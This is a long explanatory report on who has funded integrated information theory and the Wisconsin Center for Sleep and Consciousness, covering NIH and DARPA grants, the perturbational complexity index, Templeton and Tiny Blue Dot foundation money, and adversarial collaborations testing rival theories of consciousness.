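# Who has paid for integrated information theory and the Wisconsin Center for Sleep and Consciousness

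## The Wisconsin center, its theory and its federal grants

Integrated information theory (IIT) is a theory of what consciousness is and how much of it a given brain, animal or machine has. It was developed by Giulio Tononi, a psychiatrist and neuroscientist who trained in Pisa, spent the 1990s at the Neurosciences Institute in New York and San Diego, and has worked at the University of Wisconsin–Madison since 2001. He and the sleep researcher Chiara Cirelli lead the Wisconsin Center for Sleep and Consciousness ("the Center"), also called the Wisconsin Institute for Sleep and Consciousness. Some critics of IIT argue that private money and publicity have given the theory more standing than its evidence justifies. Judging that argument requires knowing who paid for what. The federal government has funded Tononi's laboratory since the year he arrived in Wisconsin.

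The Center's two subjects, sleep and consciousness, are practical to study together because a healthy sleeper loses and regains consciousness every night, without drugs or injury, while the brain stays active. Tononi's biography on the Center's website lists his main contribution to sleep research as the synaptic homeostasis hypothesis, an account of why animals need to sleep, and his main contribution to consciousness research as IIT.

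IIT starts from experience and works toward the brain. Tononi argues that any experience is a single whole and is also specific, one of an enormous number that a person could have had. A conscious system must therefore have parts that affect one another so thoroughly that the whole does something the parts could not do separately. A digital camera fails this test. Its million light sensors can register a vast number of different pictures, but each sensor works alone, so cutting the chip in half would leave two smaller cameras that worked as before. Cutting through the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, would change what the cells on both sides do.

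Phi, written Φ, is a measure of this. To calculate it, a theorist first works out how much a system's present state constrains its past and future states. The theorist then severs the connections between two groups of parts, on paper, and calculates again, repeating this for every possible cut. Φ is roughly the smallest difference that any cut makes. If some cut makes no difference, Φ is zero and the system is really two systems. The number of possible cuts grows so quickly with the number of parts that nobody can compute Φ for a human brain. The theory also includes the much stronger claim that an experience is identical to a causal structure of this kind. This implies that a fairly simple circuit, wired in the right way, would have some experience, which many critics find impossible to accept.

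The money for this work comes from grants, gifts and endowed chairs. To win a research grant from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of biomedical research, a scientist submits a plan with specific aims. Outside scientists score it against competing plans, and officials at one of NIH's institutes consider the scores when deciding whether to fund it. If they do, the university receives money for that project for a fixed number of years. A private foundation may run a similar contest, but its trustees choose the subject and can skip outside review. A donor can also give money to a university, often for a particular laboratory, and may ask for no results. For an endowed chair, the university invests a sum and spends the income on whoever holds the professorship. Tononi holds the David P. White Chair in Sleep Medicine and a distinguished professorship in consciousness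 science, and Cirelli has held a chair in sleep research since September 2024.

A reviewed grant, unlike a gift, is evidence that other scientists, many of them competitors for the same money, thought a plan worth paying for. It is evidence only about that plan, not about the laboratory's other ideas.

### NIH grants for the study of sleep

Neurotree, a database of scientists' careers that reproduces NIH abstracts, lists Tononi's Wisconsin grants in order. The first, for 2001 to 2004, paid for work on rats. The brain releases the chemical noradrenaline mostly during waking, and Tononi had noticed that an enzyme that inactivates it builds up the longer an animal stays awake. He wanted to know whether this buildup was the brain's response to too much noradrenaline.

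In September 2005 Tononi won one of that year's 13 Pioneer Awards, non-renewable NIH grants to individual scientists for risky research. Basu (2005) announced the award for the university in *Prestigious award for scientist exploring consciousness and sleep* and put its value at up to $500,000 a year for five years. That headline mentions consciousness before sleep, but Tononi's own summary for NIH opens with "The problem I intend to address is the function of sleep" and does not contain the word "consciousness".

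He proposed to spend the award on testing the synaptic homeostasis hypothesis. It holds that learning during the day strengthens synapses, the junctions between brain cells, until by evening they use more energy than the brain can sustain, and that sleep weakens them back to a baseline. According to the hypothesis, the large, slow electrical waves of deep sleep are a sign that the synapses need weakening and also help to weaken them.

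Most of the later NIH grants funded tests of some consequence of this idea. One, for 2006 to 2010, funded a test in people. Volunteers practiced a task that uses a known patch of cortex and then slept wearing a net of 256 electrodes. The hypothesis predicted that this patch would have larger slow waves than usual, and that temporarily immobilizing a volunteer's arm would have the opposite effect. Two further grants, running between 2010 and 2017, funded studies that applied the hypothesis to the adolescent brain and to the damage that prolonged waking might do to cells.

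The National Institute of Mental Health, part of NIH, funded a larger effort through a planning grant for a Conte Center, its term for a group of laboratories that work together on one question. According to Grantome's copy of the NIH record, the grant ran from September 2007 to June 2012, with $943,910 for the last budget period, and a specially convened panel reviewed the application. Cirelli led the animal experiments, and Tononi led the sleep recordings in healthy people. A group at Washington University used the same learning tasks and scanned for changes in brain metabolism. The fourth project examined whether slow waves could predict which patients with major depression would improve after a night without sleep, as some do.

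The biggest NIH award came in 2014, from the National Institute of Neurological Disorders and Stroke. Sleep Review, a trade magazine, reported $1.6 million for the first year and a recommended total of $7.7 million over five years. The grant was for research on "local sleep". Tononi's group had found that small clusters of cells in a rat's cortex can briefly fall silent, as they do in deep sleep, while the rest of the brain is awake, and that this happens more often the longer the rat stays up. Cirelli was to look for the same thing in flies, Tononi in mice, and M. Felice Ghilardi of the City College of New York in people. The experiments were meant to test whether the cells fall silent because they have learned too much or merely because they have fired too much.

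Cirelli's current grant continues this line. According to NIH's database, the grant, *Local sleep and mental fatigue*, runs from March 2024 to November 2028, with $555,340 in the first fiscal year. The suffix "A1" in the project number marks a revised application, so an earlier version had failed to win funding. Cirelli suspects that Martinotti cells, a type of inhibitory neuron, switch off their neighbors in a tired brain. Her group plans to silence these cells in sleep-deprived animals to see whether the neighbors' silent moments stop, and to activate the cells in other animals to see whether such moments start.

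Work on the hypothesis has continued. In a June 2026 *Nature Neuroscience* study, Cirelli, Tononi and two colleagues induced the on-and-off firing of deep sleep in the cortex of awake mice, and concluded that this firing served some of the functions of sleep. "We provided direct evidence that these on and off patterns are what really matter," Cirelli told de Chassey (2026), whose article *Making waves* also mentions that Cirelli and Tononi are married.

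These grants are good evidence of the laboratory's competence. Reviewers at two or more NIH institutes judged its sleep research worth several million dollars over two decades, and the work made predictions that could have failed. But the reviewers were assessing a different hypothesis, so their approval is not support for IIT.

### Defense Department money

At the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), a program manager sets a goal, chooses teams and pays them in phases. Tononi first appears in one of these programs in 2008, as a member of IBM's team for SyNAPSE, a project to build a computer with the size and power consumption of a small mammal's brain. UW–Madison's *Cognitive computing* puts funding for the team's first phase at $4.9 million, and Modha (2008), the IBM researcher in charge, named Tononi as the Wisconsin partner among groups at Stanford, Cornell, Columbia and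 elsewhere. Tononi worked with the IBM and Columbia scientists on what the university called the software, and much of that work was deciding which kinds of neuron a machine could do without. DARPA then gave IBM and its partners, again including Wisconsin, another $16.1 million for a prototype chip, according to R&D World's *Moving Closer to a Cognitive Computing Chip*. Both figures are for the whole team. The project drew on Tononi's knowledge of how brains are built and did not require IIT.

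In 2023 DARPA made an award directly to the university rather than to a company-led team. It pays for a joint study by the Center and the university's Center for Healthy Minds, which the psychologist Richard Davidson founded. *UW–Madison to launch novel research on suicide prevention and well-being* (Harris, 2023) describes a 30-month contract worth up to $14 million. The contract is part of DARPA's *STRENGTHEN* program, a response to the suicides of more than 30,000 service members and veterans since September 2001. Participants learn meditation from an app during the day, and at night they receive weak electrical stimulation intended to make the brain more receptive to what they practiced.

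The award is a cooperative agreement, under which agency staff stay involved in the work. HigherGov's *Cooperative Agreement HR00112320033* shows that DARPA's commitment rose from $2,426,048 at the start to $14,069,884 by August 2025, and that the end date moved from February 2025 to April 2026, so DARPA evidently chose to continue past the opening phase. The recipient is the University of Wisconsin System. Neither the award record nor the university's announcement shows how the money is divided between the two centers, so the full $14 million should not be counted as funding for Tononi's laboratory.

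The Center's part of the study is the stimulation, which builds on the sleep research. Two high-frequency currents cross deep in the brain, where the small difference between their frequencies produces a slow beat that cells can follow. *Enhancement of Sleep Slow Wave Activity using Transcranial Electrical Stimulation* describes a version in which 21 healthy people received about ten three-minute bursts a night during deep sleep, aimed at a part of the frontal cortex where slow waves often begin. Schaeffer, Haber and colleagues (2026) published the interim analysis in July 2026. Larissa Albantakis, William Marshall and Melanie Boly, who have all written papers on IIT with Tononi, are co-authors. Their authorship doesn't prove that DARPA paid their salaries, but if defense money has helped the theory, it most likely did so through shared staff.

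A smaller defense project followed in 2024. Its registry entry, which ClinicalTrials.Veeva reproduces under the title *Rapid Eye Movement Restoration and Enhancement for Sleep-deprived Trauma-adaptation*, describes using the same kind of stimulation during naps to increase REM sleep, the stage with the most vivid dreams, and testing whether people then cope better with emotional pictures. The grant number begins with the code of DARPA's contracting office, and BiotechHunter's copy of the entry lists the Defense Department as a collaborator. The news page of the Wisconsin Institute for Sleep and Consciousness also reports a 2023 Defense Department grant to one of its members, the neurologist Rama Maganti, for research on traumatic brain injury.

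By June 2025, the university had lost at least $12 million in federal grants to the Trump administration's research cuts, according to The Daily Cardinal's *A UW-Madison researcher studied social media's impact on teens* (2025). Most of that was for a single $10 million project on adolescents and social media. The Center's largest award, the DARPA agreement, was not cut, since HigherGov still listed it as ongoing at its full value two months later. That does not show that Cirelli's NIH grant is safe, because the agency has to renew it each year.

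### Magnetic pulses and the measurement of consciousness

The experiment that did most to connect the Center's two subjects is from 2005. Massimini, Ferrarelli and colleagues, including Tononi, wanted to know why consciousness fades in sleep although the brain remains active. They could not find out by recording the brain's spontaneous activity, because two regions may be active at the same time without affecting each other. So they held a magnetic coil over the scalps of six volunteers, sent a brief pulse into the premotor area of the cortex, which helps to plan movement, and tracked the response across the head with a dense array of electrodes.

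*Breakdown of cortical effective connectivity during sleep* (2005) reported that in quiet waking, the area under the coil responded after about 15 milliseconds, and a series of waves then traveled to connected areas several centimeters away. In deep sleep the first response was stronger, but it died out quickly and didn't spread. IIT predicts this failure to spread, and the laboratory's own publication list puts the paper under "integrated information theory". But several other theories also tie consciousness to communication between distant brain areas, and any of them would lead one to expect the same result.

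The 2005 experiment produced pictures that a researcher had to interpret by eye. Eight years later Casali and colleagues (2013), in *A Theoretically Based Index of Consciousness Independent of Sensory Processing and Behavior*, turned the response into a number, the perturbational complexity index (PCI). They recorded the first 300 milliseconds after the pulse from 60 electrodes and estimated which points on the cortex the signals came from. Then they filled in a large table with a row for each point and a column for each instant, writing 1 where the pulse had caused significant activity and 0 everywhere else. Finally they compressed the table with the Lempel-Ziv method, a relative of the one that shrinks computer files, which counts how many distinct patterns are needed to describe a string of digits. In symbols,

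PCI = c × log₂L / (L × H)

where c is that count, L is the number of entries in the table, and H is a correction for how many of the entries are 1s. The correction prevents a strong response from scoring high merely because it is strong, and a completely random table would score close to 1.

A response scores low if it stays local, because the table is then nearly empty and compresses well. It also scores low if it spreads everywhere but every area does the same thing, as when a strong pulse sets off a slow wave in a sleeper. The table is then full but so repetitive that it still compresses well. A high score needs many areas to respond to the pulse in different ways, the combination of unity and variety that Tononi finds in experience. Casali and colleagues applied the index to 208 recording sessions in 52 people.

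| Condition | People | Range of PCI | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awake, healthy | 32 | 0.44–0.67 | 0.55 |
| Deep sleep | 6 | 0.18–0.28 | 0.24 |
| Midazolam sedation | 6 | 0.23–0.31 | 0.28 |
| Propofol anesthesia | 6 | 0.13–0.30 | 0.23 |
| Xenon anesthesia | 6 | 0.12–0.31 | 0.23 |
| Light propofol sedation | 6 | 0.34–0.42 | 0.39 |
| Vegetative state | 6 | 0.19–0.31 | 0.24 |
| Minimally conscious state | 6 | 0.32–0.49 | 0.39 |
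| Emerged from minimally conscious state | 6 | 0.37–0.52 | 0.43 |
| Locked-in syndrome (aware but almost wholly paralyzed) | 2 | 0.51–0.62 | 0.57 |

No healthy person scored below 0.44 awake or above 0.31 while unconscious. One volunteer scored 0.46 in the sleep stage associated with dreaming and reported a dream on waking, which suggests that the index follows experience rather than mere wakefulness. Casali and colleagues called the study hypothesis-generating, noted that 20 patients were few, and warned that a pulse aimed at damaged cortex could give a misleadingly low value. Because unresponsive patients cannot confirm the result, a later study, *Stratification of unresponsive patients by an independently validated index of brain complexity* (2016), first checked the index in 150 people who could report whether they had been conscious, and only then applied it to patients who could not.

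NIH funded very little of the PCI's development. The funding statement in Casali and colleagues' paper lists no NIH grant. It credits Belgium's national research fund, the European Union, the Italian government, the region of Lombardy, some smaller European bodies and two private American foundations, the James S. McDonnell Foundation and the Mind Science Foundation. According to the same paper, Adenauer Casali and Marcello Massimini, both in Milan, conceived the index. Tononi helped write the article and design two earlier experiments whose data it reused. Wisconsin's ethics committee approved these experiments, one on sleep and one on midazolam, each with six volunteers. The Pioneer Award cannot have paid for the 2005 experiment either, since NIH announced the award on September 29 of that year and *Science* published the results the next day.

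Federal sleep money did reach consciousness research indirectly. Grantome links 67 publications to the Conte planning grant, and six of the ten most recent are about dreaming, spontaneous thought or loss of consciousness under anesthesia. One of the six, *Is consciousness frontal?*, concerns a point of dispute between IIT and its main rival, global neuronal workspace theory, which gives the front of the brain a larger role. The six papers were published in 2017 and 2018, at least five years after the grant ended. Scientists often credit several grants for one paper, so the list cannot show how much this grant contributed. It probably paid for recordings, equipment and training that the laboratory continued to use.

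A health agency would understandably sooner pay for an index like the PCI than for IIT itself. Doctors need to know whether a patient who cannot move or speak is aware, and an accurate bedside test is useful whatever consciousness turns out to be. Reviewers can check such a test against the reports of people who wake up, and they can approve of it without believing IIT. The PCI does not compute Φ, which Casali and colleagues described as workable only for small simulated systems or under very restrictive assumptions. Their premise is that consciousness depends on specialized brain areas interacting as a whole, and the papers they cite for it include one by Stanislas Dehaene and Jean-Pierre Changeux, the leading proponents of the workspace theory. Reviewers have no comparable way to check the claim that experience is identical to integrated information, because no recording from a patient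 could distinguish it from the more modest claim that the two go together.

The one grant on Neurotree's list that directly addresses Tononi's ideas about consciousness stays within these limits. From 2016 to 2019, NIH paid him and Matthew Banks, also at Wisconsin, to test in rodents the proposal that anesthetics work by causing a "breakdown of information integration" between the cortex and the thalamus, the relay station beneath it. They planned to record from the separate layers of the cortex as animals lost and regained consciousness, and to switch particular layers and groups of thalamic cells on and off. Anesthesia is a medical problem, and the experiments could have shown that the cells the two scientists suspected, in the upper layers of the cortex, made no difference. That result would have refuted their hypothesis about cell layers but not IIT's account of what consciousness is.

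## Foundations and private donors that paid for the theory

NIH's grants did not test the claim that an experience is identical to integrated information. Tononi and Boly, who develop that claim, thank three non-governmental supporters in their long overview of the theory, *Integrated Information Theory* (2025): the Templeton World Charity Foundation (TWCF), the Tiny Blue Dot Foundation and a fellowship named after the Fries family.

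Hendren, Grasso and Juel list more funders in *Integrated Information Theory*, the home page of the IIT Wiki, the Center's online guide to the theory. They credit the same two foundations, Tononi's two endowed chairs, the Paul G. Allen Family Foundation and the McDonnell Foundation, as well as two public funders, NIH and a Canadian government research council. The list has no dates or sums, and the overview's statement covers a single work, so neither establishes that IIT's funding shifted from public to private over time.

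Readers also can't tell from a funding acknowledgment which ideas the money paid for, or whether the authors would have written the same thing without it. Tononi and Boly add the usual disclaimer that the opinions are their own. A better way to look for a funder's influence is to compare what the scientists promised the funder with what they later published.

That comparison is impossible for the endowed chairs, because their income requires no proposal. Tononi can spend it on work that no reviewer has approved. One of his two chairs is in sleep medicine, so a gift for sleep research has also helped to support IIT. The wiki lists the McDonnell Foundation, which helped to pay for the PCI, and the Allen foundation, set up by the Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, but doesn't describe what they funded. TWCF publishes a summary of each project it funds.

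### What the Templeton World Charity Foundation bought

TWCF is a private foundation based in the Bahamas, one of three charities set up by the investor John Templeton. It is separate from the better-known John Templeton Foundation. Since 2013 it has made at least six grants to the Center's scientists for their own projects.

| Subject | Leader | Dates | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information and causation | Tononi | Nov. 2013–Oct. 2016 | $895,449 |
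| Consciousness and intelligence in people and machines | Tononi | Dec. 2017–Dec. 2020 | $899,868 |
| Causation and free will | Albantakis | Jan. 2021–Dec. 2023 | $233,888 |
| The PCI in rodents | Cirelli | Aug. 2022–Aug. 2024 | $230,000 |
| Meaning, value and purpose | Tononi | June 2023–June 2024 | – |
| Meaning, value and purpose, second grant | Tononi | May 2026–May 2029 | $1,000,000 |

TWCF committed about $3 million to the theory itself, not counting the rodent study and the first grant on meaning. That is less than half of what NIH recommended for the Center's research on local sleep in 2014 alone. Theoretical work is cheap because it needs salaries and computers but no animals or sleep laboratory, so a fairly small donor can make a large difference to it. *Explore the projects we've funded*, TWCF's list of its grants, also includes $3,499,941 for Wisconsin to test IIT and its main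 rival in animals. That grant belongs with the foundation's contests between theories.

The first grant was for *Integrated Information as Maximally Irreducible Causation*. Tononi proposed to turn IIT's notion of information into a general theory of cause and effect. Part of the work was to find the scale at which a system has the most causal power, which might be a coarse one, such as groups of neurons rather than individual neurons. Another part used simulated organisms that evolve in a simulated world. Tononi predicted that their internal causal structure would come to "match" the structure of their surroundings. He also wanted his measure to become a standard tool for studying complex adaptive systems.

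Some of this has lasted in the 2025 overview, which includes an account of how experience matches the environment and an analysis of which events actually cause which. The standard tool has fared less well. The *Integrated Information Theory Wiki* (2024), by Hendren, Grasso and colleagues, includes a technical question about why Φ is "impossible to calculate for systems larger than a few units". A biologist analyzing an ant colony or a network of genes would have to use an approximation.

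For the second grant, *Beyond the Turing Test*, Tononi promised to develop tools for characterizing consciousness, investigate why only certain parts of the brain support it, and "establish" that computers may equal or surpass people in intelligence but not in consciousness. The project summary already contains the reason, which is that machines running AI algorithms do not integrate information in the right way and "hence they cannot be conscious". TWCF lists five resulting papers, mostly about IIT's foundations and mathematics. One of them introduced version 4.0 of the theory in 2023, almost three years after the grant ended. TWCF therefore helped pay for the current version of IIT, which is probably the most important result of its funding to Wisconsin.

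Larissa Albantakis's grant, *Measuring Causation*, addressed an argument against free will. The argument holds that because brain activity precedes every action and could in principle be used to predict it, a person's neurons make the choice, not the person. Albantakis replied that predicting an action is different from identifying its cause. She proposed to develop a formal test of the difference on simulated agents controlled by artificial neural networks, in which a researcher can trace every cause. A separate private fund pays for schizophrenia research at her laboratory, the 4C Computational Psychiatry Lab, according to its list of funders, *Support*.

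By 2025 Tononi and Boly were making claims that went far beyond what a formal test could establish. They write that people have "genuine free will" and that people, not their neurons, cause their actions. The argument depends on the premises that only conscious things exist in the full sense and that "only what exists can cause". A simulation can help make a definition of causation precise, but it cannot test whether an unconscious neuron fully exists.

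TWCF funded the wiki through the first of two grants called *Meaning, value, purpose, and their place in nature*. An ontology is an account of what exists, and Tononi wanted to extend IIT into an "intrinsic ontology" that starts from experience instead of matter. He promised mathematical and computational tools for exploring what this would mean for human flourishing, a free software toolbox, and a wiki to explain the ideas. The grant ended on June 14, 2024, and Hendren and colleagues released version 1.0 of the wiki sixteen days later. It covers the theory of consciousness in detail, from the axioms to the calculation of Φ. In that version, the part on the implications of the intrinsic ontology, which was closest to the grant's stated purpose, was still "in development", as was the part on IIT's empirical validation.

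It has since paid for another attempt through the second *Meaning, Value, Purpose, and Their Place in Nature* grant, which began in May 2026. In the grant, Tononi connects the work to a "profound crisis of meaning" in society. He hopes to give the insights of religious and spiritual traditions a scientific foundation, and he points out that this fits John Templeton's wish to discover "new spiritual information". Several phrases from the grant also appear in the 2025 overview, including the complaint that science has made our place in the universe seem "peripheral and ephemeral".

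The overview came before the application, so the shared phrases are more likely to come from Tononi reusing his own language than from changing the theory to suit his funder. Applicants also emphasize whatever a funder cares about, as Tononi did with sleep when he described his Pioneer Award project for NIH. The 2013 project summary already described experience as "a fundamental property of reality", so the metaphysics was not added recently to win the latest grant. TWCF probably did affect the balance of the work. Three of its grants since 2021 have paid the Center to write about free will, meaning and purpose, subjects on which IIT is especially hard to test.

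Cirelli's grant, *Investigating the contribution of different cortical areas and layers to consciousness*, is the exception. Her team set out to validate a version of the PCI in mice and rats while recording from hundreds of neurons at once. They then planned to find out which areas and layers of the cortex track the level of consciousness most closely. Theories of consciousness disagree about this, so the results could count for or against IIT.

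### Tiny Blue Dot's money and advisers

Elizabeth R. Koch founded the Tiny Blue Dot Foundation, which has filed tax returns since 2014. ProPublica's summary of those returns, *Tiny Blue Dot Inc*, lists about $121 million in contributions received between 2015 and 2023, including $75 million in 2020. Koch is the only manager the foundation names as a major contributor. The foundation supports many kinds of brain research, including trials of psilocybin and MDMA, and at least some of its money has gone directly to work on IIT.

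One project that Tononi led, *Estimate Integrated Information for Computer Architectures*, was meant to show that a machine can be intelligent without being conscious. His group worked with pairs of small systems made of logic gates, the elementary switches of a digital circuit. In each pair, one system was a basic computer that simulated the other perfectly, so the two behaved identically. The group used IIT to compare how the gates in each system affected one another.

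The project's first step was to show that two systems can be equivalent in function but not in experience. The second was to show that this holds however an observer groups a computer's gates into larger units, or its operations into longer steps, because a critic could otherwise object that the computer becomes conscious when described at the right scale. The third was to extend the argument to certain machines that can run any program, even a detailed simulation of a human brain. According to IIT, such a machine would have negligible consciousness, because consciousness depends on how the hardware's parts affect one another and not on what the program does.

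As with TWCF's *Beyond the Turing Test*, Tononi announced the conclusion before the work was complete: "We expect this Project to show" that conventional computers cannot support consciousness. The result is a deduction from IIT's postulates that anyone can check regardless of who paid, so the early announcement is less worrying than it would be for an experiment. But a deduction cannot support the postulates it starts from. People who already accept IIT can conclude that an ordinary computer could imitate a person without feeling anything, while those who think a perfect simulation of a brain would be conscious have another reason to reject IIT.

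A companion project aimed to test the theory on people by estimating, from a map of the connections in the human brain, which regions support consciousness according to IIT. Tononi reported that preliminary results fit the theory and favored regions at the back of the cortex. The publications listed for the computer project date from 2019 to 2021, and two of them are about why space feels extended, a topic that now has its own pages in the wiki. The foundation was evidently paying for the development of IIT in general as well as for research on machines.

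How much it paid is harder to determine, because its tax returns name universities and not laboratories.

| Tax year | Paid to Wisconsin | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | About $2.5 million | "Research" |
| 2022 | $2,488,028 | The brain basis of consciousness; meditation and brain stimulation; psilocybin |
| 2023 | $644,313 | Meditation and brain stimulation; psychedelics |
| 2024 | $381,148 | Meditation and brain stimulation; psilocybin |

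The 2022 figure is from the foundation's *Return of Private Foundation* (2023). The others are from services that compile such returns. Granted AI lists the 2020 payment, which went to the university's fundraising foundation. The 2023 and 2024 figures are from Kindora's *Tiny Blue Dot*, which dates each return a year late. Grantable's *Tiny Blue Dot Inc* confirms the total for 2024. Together, the payments add up to about $6 million. Impala, another such service, puts the foundation's giving to Wisconsin's fundraising foundation at $7.2 million but doesn't break the sum down by year.

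Only the payments for 2020 and 2022 could include much money for IIT. The 2022 grant covered research on the "physical substrate of consciousness", a phrase that IIT's supporters often use. It also covered meditation and psilocybin, and the tax return does not show how much went to each. Tiny Blue Dot has spent more on the theory than TWCF if most of the money from those two years went to Tononi's group, but it may have spent less if most went to the other studies. When Tononi and Boly thanked the foundation in 2025, they could have been referring to money it had paid years before.

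The people who run and advise the foundation have a stake in the theory. Tononi sits on its advisory board, and its biography of him, *Giulio Tononi, M.D., Ph.D*, describes his consciousness research as "currently funded" by the foundation. Its chief scientist is Christof Koch, a neuroscientist and one of IIT's leading advocates, who is not related to Elizabeth Koch. The foundation's biography of him, *Christof Koch, Ph.D*, describes him as responsible for its scientific strategy. The latest of his books listed there is subtitled *Why Consciousness is Widespread but Can't be Computed*, which is close to the conclusion of Tononi's computer project.

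Koch is also the foundation's president and chairman. The 2022 return reports a salary of $103,299 for an average of ten hours a week. That year he also worked at the Allen Institute, a research center in Seattle. The foundation gave the institute $1,034,198 for research on consciousness and psychedelics and paid it $241,785 for consulting. These public disclosures are not evidence that anyone broke a rule, and a foundation that wants to fund research on consciousness has good reason to consult people who study it.

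Still, the arrangement is very different from NIH review, which keeps an applicant's close collaborators out of the scoring. When a foundation's chief scientist favors a theory and the theory's author advises the foundation, the funding is weak evidence that disinterested experts found the theory promising. Koch became chief scientist in 2021, but Tononi's group had already published papers from the computer project in 2019, so Koch's appointment cannot explain why the foundation first paid for IIT, though it may help explain why it continued.

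### Perception Box grants

Since 2023 most of Tiny Blue Dot's research grants have been for work on the "Perception Box" rather than integrated information theory. The term is Elizabeth Koch's name for the mental box in which, in her account, each person lives. She says that genes and upbringing build its walls, which expand in states such as wonder and contract in fear or anger. The foundation pays for research on ways to expand them. In September 2025 it announced that it had awarded over $40 million to 34 projects since 2023, on subjects including heated yoga, breathwork, anorexia and grief (Tiny Blue Dot Foundation, 2025).

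That total is hard to reconcile with the foundation's other figures. No single grant may exceed $900,000, so 34 grants could total at most $30.6 million. According to Grantable, the foundation paid out about $13.5 million in grants of every kind in 2023 and 2024. Money promised for later years would explain some of the gap between these payments and the announced total, but not why that total exceeds $30.6 million. The foundation may have included grants from outside the competition.

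The rules for the 2024–2025 round were stricter than those of many private foundations. Staff first screened short letters for relevance and invited up to 30 full proposals. Outside reviewers then scored the proposals without knowing who had written them. Because such scores predict quality imperfectly, the foundation chose partly by lottery among the highest-ranked proposals, though it reserved the right to pick some projects for their relevance to its mission. Blind review and the lottery both reduce the advantage of an adviser's laboratory, but the exception for relevance leaves some room for favoritism.

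Very little of this money appears to have gone to IIT. The Wisconsin grants paid for attempts to reduce people's preoccupation with themselves through meditation and brain stimulation, and to make the effects of psilocybin last longer. None of the grant descriptions mentions IIT. The foundation has also paid the University of California, Santa Barbara, to study a different theory, the conjecture that conscious experience requires quantum processes. The $40 million should therefore be left out of any total of private funding for IIT.

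IIT holds that every experience is definite, with a border between what it includes and what it excludes. In its biography of Tononi, the foundation explains this by saying that each person lives in a private universe, and it makes finding ways "to expand that border" a goal for the science of consciousness. Elizabeth Koch speaks very similarly of expanding the walls of a box. This similarity may explain why IIT appealed to her foundation, but the theory's postulates don't imply anything about whether yoga or psilocybin would move the border.

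### Tononi's interest in a company

Tononi also declares in the 2025 overview that he sits on the board of Intrinsic Powers Inc. and has a financial stake in it. The company's name resembles the "intrinsic powers ontology" that he and Boly set out in the same work, but the declaration does not describe its business. He also holds rights to one US patent and two patent applications, together with the Wisconsin Alumni Research Foundation, which manages the university's inventions. Such declarations are routine in medical research. Unlike a grant, a stake in a company could make its holder richer if the underlying ideas succeed, but without knowing what Intrinsic Powers sells, it is impossible to tell whether its value depends on IIT being true.

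## The Templeton World Charity Foundation's contests between theories

TWCF designed its largest programme on consciousness, Accelerating Research on Consciousness (ARC), to test theories, because a grant to develop a theory such as IIT could end without showing whether it was right. ARC pays for adversarial collaborations, in which supporters of rival theories design a study together and fix their predictions before anyone collects data. The programme's home page lists its aims as reducing the number of theories and increasing the "legitimacy of the remaining theories". A contest could therefore damage IIT's standing, or raise it if the theory survived.

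### From a workshop to an experiment

Dawid Potgieter, a program officer at TWCF, launched the contests in 2018 and managed them until July 2022, as he recounts in *Accelerating Research on Consciousness: The Structured Adversarial Collaboration Process*. According to BBC Science Focus' *Consciousness*, the idea grew out of a 2017 Center for Open Science event, after which he began talking to consciousness researchers. He was astonished that so many theories were still viable. Christof Koch, one of IIT's main advocates, suggested a head-to-head contest, as Quanta Magazine's *What a Contest of Consciousness Theories Really Proved* reports. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman had coined the term "adversarial collaboration" for this method in the 1980s.

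In a set of slides, Potgieter (2021) contrasted the procedure with ordinary grant-making. Usually a foundation calls for proposals, supporters of each theory run and publish their own studies, and the two camps then criticize each other. Under ARC, the rivals first met at a workshop and looked for predictions that could not both be true. If they found some, they designed a joint experiment, and all its findings and data had to be published. Potgieter also warned that the process demands a great deal of commitment, that the available methods are limited, and that an experiment of this kind can only count against a hypothesis.

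Koch hosted the first workshop at the Allen Institute in Seattle over a weekend in March 2018. TWCF's *Our Structured Adversarial Collaboration Projects* lists 14 participants, including Tononi, Stanislas Dehaene for global neuronal workspace theory (GNWT), and Hakwan Lau, who later became one of IIT's best-known critics. Lau supports higher-order theories, which hold that a perception becomes conscious only when the mind does something further with it. The psychologists Lucia Melloni, Liad Mudrik and Michael Pitts also attended. During the debate Pitts sketched an experiment on a whiteboard, and Melloni and Mudrik began to improve it. *Battle of the Brain Theories* (Hawkinson, 2020) reports that the three were invited to lead the project a few hours later, and that none of them subscribed to IIT or GNWT. Pitts later recalled that he thought the suggestion had come from Tononi.

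Agreeing on the predictions took another nine months. The group never found a prediction that separated higher-order theories clearly enough from GNWT, so Lau's camp left this contest and joined a different one, against first-order theories. In Quanta Magazine's *Neuroscience Readies for a Showdown Over Consciousness Ideas* (2019), Potgieter explained that IIT and GNWT went first because they made testable and contrasting predictions, and because Tononi and Dehaene were willing "to put themselves on the line". Tononi attended four of ARC's six workshops, more than any other champion of a theory. One of the four, held in Arizona with the physicist Roger Penrose, was on quantum theories of consciousness and produced no usable experiment.

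TWCF required the leading theorists to confirm in advance that the predictions represented their theories. They could advise on the design, but *‘Outlandish’ competition seeks the brain’s source of consciousness* (Reardon, 2019) reported that they would neither collect nor interpret the data. Virginia Cooper, a TWCF adviser, told Templeton World Charity Foundation (2024) that all sides had to register their hypotheses publicly. TWCF also required that more than one laboratory run each experiment and that the data become public.

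The organizers also planned to have a leading journal review the design and commit to publishing the results, whatever they were. But scanning began in late 2020, and *PLOS ONE* did not receive the protocol from Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues (2023), *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions of global neuronal workspace*, until November 2021. *Nature* then spent almost two years reviewing the finished results. The journals' reviewers therefore saw the experiment too late to change it. According to Reardon, Tononi and Dehaene had registered their predictions by October 2019, before scanning began, so the delay does not suggest that they wrote them to fit the data.

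### The budget and who received it

Reports from 2019 describe a $20 million project, while TWCF now describes ARC as a $30 million commitment. The larger sum includes the smaller. TWCF's *Adversarial Collaboration Drives Breakthroughs in Understanding Human Consciousness* explains that two-thirds of the $30 million was for up to five large contests. TWCF has funded five, and three of them test IIT.

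| IIT's opponent | Led from | Grant period | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| GNWT, in people | Max Planck Institute for Empirical Aesthetics, Frankfurt | Sept. 2019–Aug. 2024 | About $5 million |
| GNWT, in animals | University of Wisconsin–Madison | Dec. 2021–Nov. 2024 | $3,499,941 |
| Predictive processing | University of Amsterdam | Mar. 2022–Feb. 2025 | $3,854,199 |

The three grants total about $12.4 million, roughly three-fifths of the money for contests and four times what TWCF committed directly to IIT. But most of this paid for experiments at other institutions, and GNWT and predictive processing benefited from the tests as much as IIT did, so it would be a mistake to count it as funding for IIT.

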